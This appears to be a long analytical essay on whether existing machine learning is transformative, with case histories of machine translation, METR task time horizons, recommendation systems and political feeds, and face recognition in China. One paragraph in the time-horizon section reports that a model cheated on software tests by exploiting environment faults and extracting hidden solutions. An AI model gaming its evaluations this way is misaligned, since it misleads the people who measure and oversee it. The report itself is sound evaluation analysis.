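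An early version translated 48% of 73 short test sentences acceptably. Researchers then improved the method for more than twenty years. One important change was translating whole phrases instead of single words, but much of the progress came from using more text. By 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google were estimating the first factor from up to two trillion tokens, and translations were still improving as they added more.

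Neural translation replaced both factors with a single trained system. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one LSTM to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list. A list of fixed length is a poor container for a long sentence. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a solution called attention, which lets the network consult the whole source sentence before it writes each word. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers for source word $i$, the network prepares to write word $t$ by computing

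$$c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} h_i$$

The weights $\alpha_{ti}$ are positive and add up to one, and the network learns to set them. After translating "the black cat" as far as "le chat", it should put most of the weight on "black" and write "noir".

Google adopted this approach for its public service in 2016. Yonghui Wu and colleagues asked people to rate translations of simple, isolated sentences, and found 60% fewer errors on average than with Google's phrase-based system. The new system was a deep LSTM with attention, so nearly all its ideas were known in 2015. Google added scale and a lot of engineering. A year later the transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrent layers. As the compute estimates showed, how much of a breakthrough that was depends on the size of the model.

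Developers of general language models stopped building dedicated translators. Their new idea was to train one predictor on text of every kind and then describe the task to it in words. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 only to predict the next token of web text. When its prompt included a few example translations, it scored 11.5 on the BLEU scale from French to English. GPT-3, which had nearly the same design and 117 times as many parameters, scored 39.2 in 2020. Size was not the only reason for the improvement, because OpenAI had filtered most foreign-language pages out of GPT-2's training text, while about 7% of GPT-3's was in languages other than English. But the increases in size and in foreign-language text were both incremental changes, and together they turned a nearly useless translator into a fairly good one.

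### Effects on trade and on translators

The best causal evidence predates neural translation. In 2014 eBay introduced its own statistical system to translate listings for Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America. In a 2019 paper in *Management Science*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu compared American eBay sales to Spanish-speaking Latin America with sales to unaffected countries, before and after the change, and estimated that the new system raised exports by 10.9%. The improvement in quality was moderate, as human judges accepted about 90% of the new system's translations of item titles, up from about 82% for the old system.

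This design is fairly convincing because eBay's buyers did not choose when the system changed. But an earlier version of the paper put the effect at 17.5%, so the estimate depends on how the researchers make the comparison. The study also covers only one website, and some of the extra sales may have replaced purchases elsewhere.

Studies of translators provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less for each additional percentage point in the use of Google Translate. They estimate that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs, a figure that counts jobs never created rather than people dismissed. Places that use Google Translate more may also differ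 in other ways that affect the demand for translators.

In a 2025 paper, Ole Teutloff and colleagues analysed more than three million job postings on a freelance platform from around the time of ChatGPT's release. They found that demand for skills the chatbot could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50% below its expected trend, with the steepest fall in jobs lasting one to three weeks. The timing makes ChatGPT a plausible cause. But freelance platforms handle many small, self-contained jobs, so the result may not apply to translators with permanent posts or long contracts.

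Much of the evidence on pay comes from translators' own reports. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work had more reason to reply, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause.

### Why the last few errors matter most

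A cost calculation helps explain why a moderate improvement in machine translation could raise eBay's exports quickly, while many professional translators kept their work through decades of progress. Suppose a publisher needs a translation of a book with 5,000 sentences. A human translator takes 300 hours at $60 an hour, or $18,000 in total, and makes no mistakes. A machine translates the book for almost nothing. The publisher can then pay someone $6,000 to check the result, plus the human translator's rate of $3.60 for each sentence that needs translating again, or publish it unchecked and lose an estimated $50 of future business for every wrong sentence.

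If the machine gets a share $q$ of the sentences right, the checked version costs $6{,}000 + 18{,}000(1-q)$ dollars and the unchecked version costs $250{,}000(1-q)$.

| Sentences right | Checked | Unchecked | Cheapest choice | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,600 | $175,000 | Human translator | 300 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | Checked machine | 250 |
| 80% | $9,600 | $50,000 | Checked machine | 160 |
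| 95% | $6,900 | $12,500 | Checked machine | 115 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 | Checked machine | 109 |
| 98% | $6,360 | $5,000 | Unchecked machine | 0 |

The machine is useless to this publisher if its accuracy is below 33%. Raising accuracy from 95% to 97% saves six hours of work. Raising it to 98% saves the remaining 109 hours, because the publisher can stop checking the output once accuracy passes 97.4%. Above that point, checking costs more than the errors it prevents.

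That threshold depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong sentence costs $500, as it might in a contract or a medical leaflet, the publisher would keep its checker until accuracy reached 99.76%. If it costs $5, the publisher would use the unchecked machine once accuracy reached 28%, and every later improvement would directly cut its losses. An online listing is closer to the $5 case, because a buyer can look at the photograph and no seller would pay a translator to check thousands of cheap items. When eBay's system improved from 82% to 90%, unacceptable titles fell by almost half.

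Employment also depends on how many more books publishers order when translation gets cheaper. At 95% accuracy, each book needs 115 hours of human work instead of 300, so translators would have more work if publishers ordered over 2.6 times as many books. Once nobody checks the output, extra orders create no work for translators. Human translators make mistakes too, and real texts vary in difficulty. Firms would probably stop checking the easy material first, which would spread the sudden drop in the table over several years.

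### How long a task a model can finish

General language models now do far more than translate, and their scores soon approach the maximum on ordinary tests. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a 57-subject test, in 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% a year later. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, therefore introduced a measure with no built-in maximum, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

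METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The researchers estimate how long a human expert takes over each task, most of which involve software, and let the model attempt them all. They then fit a curve to the results, which has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish or fail a twelve-hour task in minutes.

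The figures in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except for those in the last row, which come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
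| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The recent values are much less certain than the older ones. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned readers to take "extremely noisy" literally. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so few tasks remain to measure a model that succeeds at most of the set.

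Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the researchers count those attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

The choice of 50% also matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. With both numbers, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.58. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at around seven seconds, though that is too far from the data to trust as a measurement. Still, the curve shows why a model can astonish its users and still need its work checked, like the translation machine at 95%.

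A steady trend in the time horizon may not mean steady progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

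METR lists several ways in which its original tasks differ from real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a small and biased sample, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because all the models are tested on similar tasks and compared with the same human times. The growth in their horizons is therefore real evidence of growing ability at self-contained software work, though it is weak evidence about other jobs.

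METR tried to fill part of this gap in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

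Records of real work also show improvement. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

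Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times higher.

A rough calculation suggests how progress can be fast even though Naam's horizons are short. It fits METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating each range of task lengths as its geometric midpoint. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are imprecise because each curve has only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the measured range. If the pattern is right, the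 agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

### Which gains needed a new idea

The methods of 2015 could still improve speech recognition and translation a great deal. Deep Speech 2 and Google's 2016 translator combined mostly known designs with more data and compute, and each removed a large share of its predecessor's errors. Both services became widely useful without the new theory of language that some sceptics thought they needed.

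General language models are much harder to fit into that account. In 2015, dialogue, summarization, translation and programming were listed as separate hopes, and now a single model does all four. This is a far larger gain in ability than that of driving systems, which still only drive, and probably the largest in any branch of machine learning over the period. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 shows that scale could produce much of this gain. But GPT-2 already depended on the transformer and on general training with web text, and the models with time horizons of hours also use human feedback and reasoning training. Nobody has built a comparable system without these ideas, so it is difficult to claim that no conceptual breakthrough occurred.

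The record since late 2024 is more favourable to existing methods. The measured horizon grew about eighteenfold in the fourteen months between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Claude Opus 4.6, and no company announced a change of method as large as the transformer. But the leading companies now publish so little about their training that an important idea could have gone unreported.

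## Case history: recommendation systems

A recommendation system chooses which videos, posts, products or advertisements each person sees, and in what order. It runs on a company's own servers, so a better model can reach every user without anyone having to buy a device, learn a skill or wait for a permit. Companies automated this task long ago, so premise 4 is hardly in doubt here. Premise 5, that billions of small choices add up to a large social change, is still an open question.

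### From one swipe to the next

Suppose a woman opens a video app that keeps a log of what she has watched, skipped, liked and shared. The app has far too many videos to examine one by one, so a fast model first picks perhaps a few thousand candidates, similar to those that she or people with similar logs have enjoyed. Engineers call this step retrieval. A slower model then predicts how she would respond to each candidate. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, write the prediction as

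$$\hat{y}_k = \mathcal{M}(X, x_j)$$

where $X$ is the user's history, $x_j$ is a candidate, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability of response $k$, such as a like, a comment or watching to the end. A typical system multiplies each probability by a weight $w_k$ and ranks the candidates by the total, $\sum_k w_k\hat{y}_k$. The woman's reaction to whatever she sees then goes into the log and becomes a new training example.

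People at the company choose the weights. When Twitter, now X, published its weights in spring 2023, a like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply gets 0.047 points from those two terms. A post with a 1% chance of each gets 0.14, so it ranks higher even though far fewer people would like it. Better predictions don't correct a bad choice of weights, and may make its effects worse.

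### From film ratings to watch time

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, for 17,770 films. The most influential method in the contest was matrix factorization, which predicts the rating of film $i$ by customer $u$ as

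$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_u$ is how generous the customer is, and $b_i$ is how well liked the film is. The last term multiplies two short lists of numbers, one for the customer's tastes and one for the film's qualities, which the program learns from the ratings. If the average is 3.6, a strict customer (−0.3) should give 4.2 stars to a popular film (+0.5) that suits her (+0.4).

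The winners of the Netflix Prize took almost three years and blended hundreds of models to cut the typical error from 0.953 stars to 0.857. Netflix never used the full blend. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the work. Netflix had already adopted two methods from the first year of the contest, and its customers were moving to streaming, where it could see what people actually watched.

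In 2016 Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described YouTube's neural recommender, in which one network reduced millions of videos to hundreds and another ranked those by expected watch time. A video that 5% of people click and then watch for eight minutes has an expected watch time of 24 seconds, so it ranks above one that 10% click and watch for one minute, which has six seconds. The networks had about a billion weights and learned from hundreds of billions of examples. Larger ranking networks made fewer errors, but the time needed to compute an answer limited their size.

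Short-video apps such as TikTok then gave these methods much more data. TikTok automatically plays one video at a time, so every swipe is a response to a known item. Someone watching 20-second clips reacts to 180 an hour, compared with six for ten-minute videos. In 2022 engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, described a recommender that could learn from new behaviour within minutes. The gain came largely from the app's design, which captures people's tastes better.

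### What more compute bought at Meta

The neural recommenders of the 2010s relied on thousands of inputs that engineers designed by hand, such as how often a user clicked on posts about a topic. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of these with the raw sequence of what each user saw and did. Its network, HSTU, is a modified transformer that predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. Such systems are called generative recommenders.

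The researchers, who worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, measured error as normalized entropy, which is a model's average prediction error divided by the error of always guessing the average response rate. A perfect model scores 0, and one that does no better than that guess scores 1. On the main engagement task, HSTU scored 0.4845, 2.7% lower than the older ranking model's 0.4982. In live tests, that modest improvement raised the engagement measure by 12.4%. On the main consumption task, a 2.5% reduction in error came with a 4.4% rise in the consumption measure.

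Error also fell steadily with compute. The fitted curve for ranking was

$$\text{NE} = 0.549 - 0.0053 \ln C$$

where $C$ is training compute per day in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations). Ten times the compute therefore lowers the error by about 0.012, and Zhai and colleagues consider even 0.001 significant. They call the relationship a power law, although the curves they print are logarithmic. The two look alike over the three orders of magnitude they tested, but they would part ways further out.

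Older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while the new ones kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. Most parameters in such systems belong to lists of numbers that represent individual items, so the totals aren't comparable with those of language models. The replacement passes the breakthrough test because the older models levelled off. The new idea was mostly the transformer, borrowed from language processing. The later gains are incremental if the methods of 2026 count as existing machine learning.

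Ding and colleagues, also at Meta, then improved HSTU with what looks like routine engineering. Their version, ULTRA-HSTU, handles histories of up to 16,000 events and saves compute by letting each event draw on only part of the history. In the largest configurations tested, it reduced error by 0.78% from a common baseline, compared with 0.44% for HSTU, and used less than a tenth of HSTU's compute per prediction. In 30-day live tests on a video service, consumption rose 4.11% and various kinds of engagement rose 2 to 8%. The "top-line" measures, which cover things like visits and daily users, rose only 0.217% and 0.037%, so better ranking evidently changed what people did in the app far more than how many people came.

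Advertising gives Meta a direct reason to keep paying for such gains. *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that Meta trains its main advertising model on several thousand graphics processors and quadrupled the training compute in 12 months. *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), also from Meta, reports that performance rises with the logarithm of compute and shows "no signs of saturation". It credits recent modelling advances with 6% more conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. Meta (2026) claims another 3% increase in conversions among targeted Instagram users from a system that can run much larger models within the time allowed for choosing an advertisement.

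These are company claims, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. The percentages may also overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports a much larger figure from Meta, a 15.7% rise in conversions, but doesn't make clear what the rise is measured against. The scaling results are more credible than the commercial totals because Zhai and Ding published their methods and several other companies have adopted similar designs.

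### Billions of users and almost no lag

Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in September 2026, up from 3.54 billion a year earlier (Meta, 2025). That is about 44% of the world's population. But the count includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages, so the number who see a ranked feed each day is lower. Instagram alone had passed 3 billion monthly users by late 2025, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*.

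The same report includes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's claim that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, a text-based app. In 2018 YouTube's Neal Mohan said that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching. In 2015 Netflix's Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt put the equivalent figure for their service at about 80%. None of these figures measures what people would have watched without the recommender.

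Small gains matter at this scale. If two billion people each see 100 ranked items a day, changing one item in a thousand alters 200 million choices daily. Meta's revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 1% increase would be worth about $650 million a quarter. A company can test a new model on some users for a month and then switch everyone over, whereas Waymo needed years to add a few thousand cars.

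The older methods had already achieved most of this reach. Facebook's apps had 2.26 billion daily users in December 2019, four years before HSTU. This supports the 2015 version of the argument as far as premise 4, although later gains in accuracy needed the transformer.

### Experiments on political feeds

The best-known test of social effects took place during the 2020 American election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual algorithm. The study included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

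The chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly a fifth and on Instagram by roughly a tenth. Guess and colleagues report that it also increased the political and untrustworthy content people saw on both platforms, and reduced uncivil content on Facebook. But they detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, lists similar null results from companion experiments that removed reshared posts or showed less content from like-minded sources. In the like-minded experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 55th percentile of opinion.

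Part of the 2020 comparison may be unrepresentative. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, which reduced the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds. For some of the trial, the researchers were therefore not comparing the chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, the researchers could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on. The table gives effects in standard deviations.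 For attitudes, positive numbers mean a conservative or pro-Kremlin shift.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

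For the combined measure, the 95% confidence interval for switching on was 0.04 to 0.21. Switching off had no statistically significant effects. A rough interval calculated from the published p-value is −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the original shift. The difference between switching on and switching off is therefore more than one result passing a significance threshold and the other just missing it.

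Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on and keep following them after it is switched off. This would explain why the 2020 trials, which only switched algorithms off, found no effect. Switching the algorithm on did lead participants to follow more conservative activists. The algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. But the researchers couldn't rule out that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed react differently from everyone else.

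A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 X users recruited during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

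Participants who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the national trend in hostility. That comparison makes the effect sound lasting, but the final survey came the day after the experiment, so the data don't show whether it lasted longer. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in that survey.

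Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant loss of engagement, but the change could still reduce engagement enough to matter to a platform. Meta regards a 0.05% rise in one of its top-line measures as highly significant, and a trial of this size can't detect an effect nearly that small.

### Two readings of small effects

One reading is that the influence of ranking is overstated. The largest trials found no effect on attitudes, and the shift on X was about a tenth of a standard deviation among active users of an unusually political platform. Most people also get their politics from family, friends, parties and television. In 2020, contrary to what many critics assumed, the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did.

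The other reading is that these trials measure the wrong thing. They change one person's feed while that person's friends, newspapers and politicians still live with the algorithm. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person's attitude depends on their own feed and on the average attitude around them:

$$y_i = a x_i + b\bar{y}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if person $i$ has the algorithmic feed and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{y}$ is the average attitude. A trial that changes a few people's feeds measures $a$, because $\bar{y}$ hardly moves. If everyone gets the algorithm, the average shifts by $a/(1-b)$. With $a = 0.05$ standard deviations, the social effect is 0.10 if $b$ is 0.5 and 0.25 if $b$ is 0.8. It would be smaller than 0.05 if people tend to react against those around them, which makes $b$ negative. The trials so far tell us almost nothing about $b$.

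They also leave out changes in what people produce. If journalists and politicians learn that angry posts spread further, they may write more of them, and then even the chronological feed will contain more angry posts. The result of a short trial may also depend partly on the month in which it took place. In a simulation described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months.

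Both readings fit the present evidence, but they predict different results for experiments that nobody has yet run at the necessary scale. A platform could change the feed for whole towns or networks of friends and compare the effect with changing it for scattered individuals. The effect in whole communities should be clearly larger if influence spreads between people, whereas both effects should be about equally small if ranking matters little. Researchers could also assign new accounts to one feed from the first day and follow them for several years to see whether the early shift on X grows, lasts or fades. They would also need to track what politicians and publishers post, ideally as a ranking change reaches different countries at different times. That comparison would be weaker than a randomized one because countries differ in many other ways.

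Regulators have acted without such evidence. In August 2026 Meta reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general, worth up to about $18.59 billion, to end litigation over teenagers' mental health. The terms include steps to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). The settlement doesn't establish that the apps caused harm. It also provides little evidence of how much of any harm was due to ranking, because the dispute concerned social media in general.

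### A change in media, but not yet in most of life

The evidence reasonably supports calling recommenders narrowly transformative in media and advertising. They now choose much of what billions of people watch and which advertisements they see, and the change looks hard to undo. When India banned TikTok, the most popular short-video app there, in June 2020, Instagram introduced a similar feed in the country within two weeks, and YouTube followed in September.

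Even this judgement needs some caution, because Facebook users given a chronological feed in 2020 still spent about four-fifths as much time there as users with the algorithmic feed. So smartphones, cheap data and the presence of friends are probably much of the reason people use social media so heavily. However, these users' friends still had the algorithm, so removing ranking for everyone might have a larger effect than that figure suggests.

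The case for change on the scale of electricity is much weaker, because the measured political effects are small, specific to one platform or known to last only days. If community-wide trials found effects several times larger than those found in trials on individuals, politics might count as a second transformed domain. Recommenders would still leave work, health and material production largely unchanged.

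## Case history: cameras, drones and other sensing systems

Surveillance, war and weather forecasting are a better test than recommendation systems of the claim that cheaper sensors matter, because someone first has to install a device that measures the world. Recommendation systems learn from clicks that a phone records anyway. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also the two examples that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave of how existing AI could be narrowly transformative.

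### Cheaper sensors, and footage nobody watches

Good series of sensor prices are scarce because manufacturers sell most sensors inside other products. The best series covers DNA sequencers, which are sensors in a broad sense, and comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The satellite figures below come from a 2014 comment in *Nature* by Michael Wulder and Nicholas Coops, and the camera prices come from the manufacturers.

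| What the buyer gets | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| One human genome | $95 million (2001) | $525 (2022) |
| A digital camera | 1.3 megapixels for at least $20,000 (Kodak, 1991) | 12 megapixels for $25 (Raspberry Pi, 2023) |
| A Landsat satellite image | $600, about 53 sold a day (before 2008) | Free, about 5,700 downloaded a day (2013) |

The camera row exaggerates the fall in price because it compares a complete professional camera from Kodak with a bare Raspberry Pi module that plugs into a small computer. The satellite row has little to do with technology. The US government decided in 2008 to give away its Landsat images, and their use grew about a hundredfold without a comparable improvement in the satellites.

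Smartwatches show that combining a cheap sensor with a simple recognition method can create a new use. The watch shines a green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat. Software then looks for irregular gaps between beats, a sign of atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of a stroke. A 2019 study by Marco Perez and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* enrolled 419,297 Apple Watch owners. The watch warned 0.52% of them about an irregular pulse. Of the 450 warned participants who then wore a medical recorder and returned usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation. Doctors had long known that an irregular pulse can be a sign of the condition, but no clinic could have monitored 400,000 people for months. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the warnings prevented any strokes.

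Labour is usually the obstacle to camera surveillance. If a city has 10,000 cameras and a guard can follow ten screens at once, watching everything in three daily shifts would take 3,000 guards, so in practice nobody sees most of the footage. Face recognition software turns the same footage into a list of who was where, which a single officer can search.

### Face recognition since 2013

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition for more than two decades. In 2018 it exactly repeated a test from October 2013, in which programs searched for a person among police photographs of 1.6 million people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) compared the best results from the two years.

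| The program failed to | Best in 2013 | Best in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| list the right person among its top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| put the right person first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| name the right person with a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Between 2010 and 2013 the leading developer cut its misses by only about 30%, and its competitors by around 10%. Grother and colleagues attribute the later gains to developers replacing their old methods with convolutional networks, and call this a revolution. The industry did change its methods, but convolutional networks were over twenty years old by then, and the refinements that Grother and colleagues mention were all public by the end of 2015. Face recognition is therefore one of the better examples of 2015 methods producing a large practical gain without later advances. However, NIST tests sealed programs, so nobody outside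 the companies knows exactly what each one contained.

The same programs did much worse on a harder search, among 12 million people. With the same limit on false alarms, even the best missed over 10%. An undated page by the Lithuanian developer Neurotechnology, *FRVT 1:N Identification*, gives 0.12% as the best miss rate in a later NIST test of this size. That test allowed three false alarms per 1,000 searches. NIST (2021) had also removed faulty images, such as faces on T-shirts and tattoos, and this lowered every developer's error rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the drop is so large that most of it is probably real.

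Progress has since slowed on the easiest photographs. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), a scientist at the American developer ROC, found almost no improvement in three years at matching pairs of police photographs. Over the same period, errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera fell by more than two-thirds. Klare suspects that some of the remaining errors involve identical twins or photographs with the wrong name attached. If so, those errors can hardly be reduced further. Better programs may never tell twins apart, and he expects other records to be used instead. NIST stopped testing in the summer of 2025 to add new data sets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025), so later comparisons will be harder.

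Accurate face recognition programs are also easy to buy. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports more than 350 entries in NIST's test of whether two images show the same person. One entry ranked just above the middle missed about 1% of true matches in its best category, at a setting that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people.

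Face recognition is harder with street cameras than at passport gates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 under good conditions and much lower accuracy on surveillance images. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the technology makes some previously infeasible identification tasks practical. The National Academies also found that accuracy still differed between demographic groups, even in the best programs.

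Even a very low rate of false alarms can be too high when a system scans large crowds. Suppose cameras scan a million faces a day, ten of them belong to wanted people, and the software spots nine of the ten. With one false alarm per 1,000 faces, police get about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. With one per 100,000 faces, they get about ten false alarms, and almost half of all alarms are correct. An improvement in accuracy of less than 0.1 percentage points can therefore determine whether a police force finds the system usable.

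### Police purchases and unrest in China

The most careful study of political effects is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing contracts. Its averages imply that local security agencies bought about 17 million high-resolution cameras in roughly six years.

Police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below the province) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests police were reacting to it.

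It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the most troubled places buy the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, some local weather makes it more likely that people will also protest nearby. The researchers asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more face recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations, their main estimate of the effect of the weather $W$ on unrest is

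$$(0.92 - 0.23A)\,W$$

where $A$ is how far the police's stock of face recognition is above average. One standard deviation more of it cuts the effect of the weather from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. The estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval runs from no reduction to a reduction of about half.

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Where police had bought both cameras and face recognition, an increase of one standard deviation in the combination cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which is consistent with the software replacing people on patrol.

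Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that policing matters and that their result doesn't merely reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. That is plausible, but the comparison gives it limited support, because the two estimates, 0.23 and 0.04, differ by only about one and a half standard errors if they are independent.

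Counting unrest from news reports is another problem, because police who are good at surveillance may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. The pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so the problem is less worrying, though it remains.

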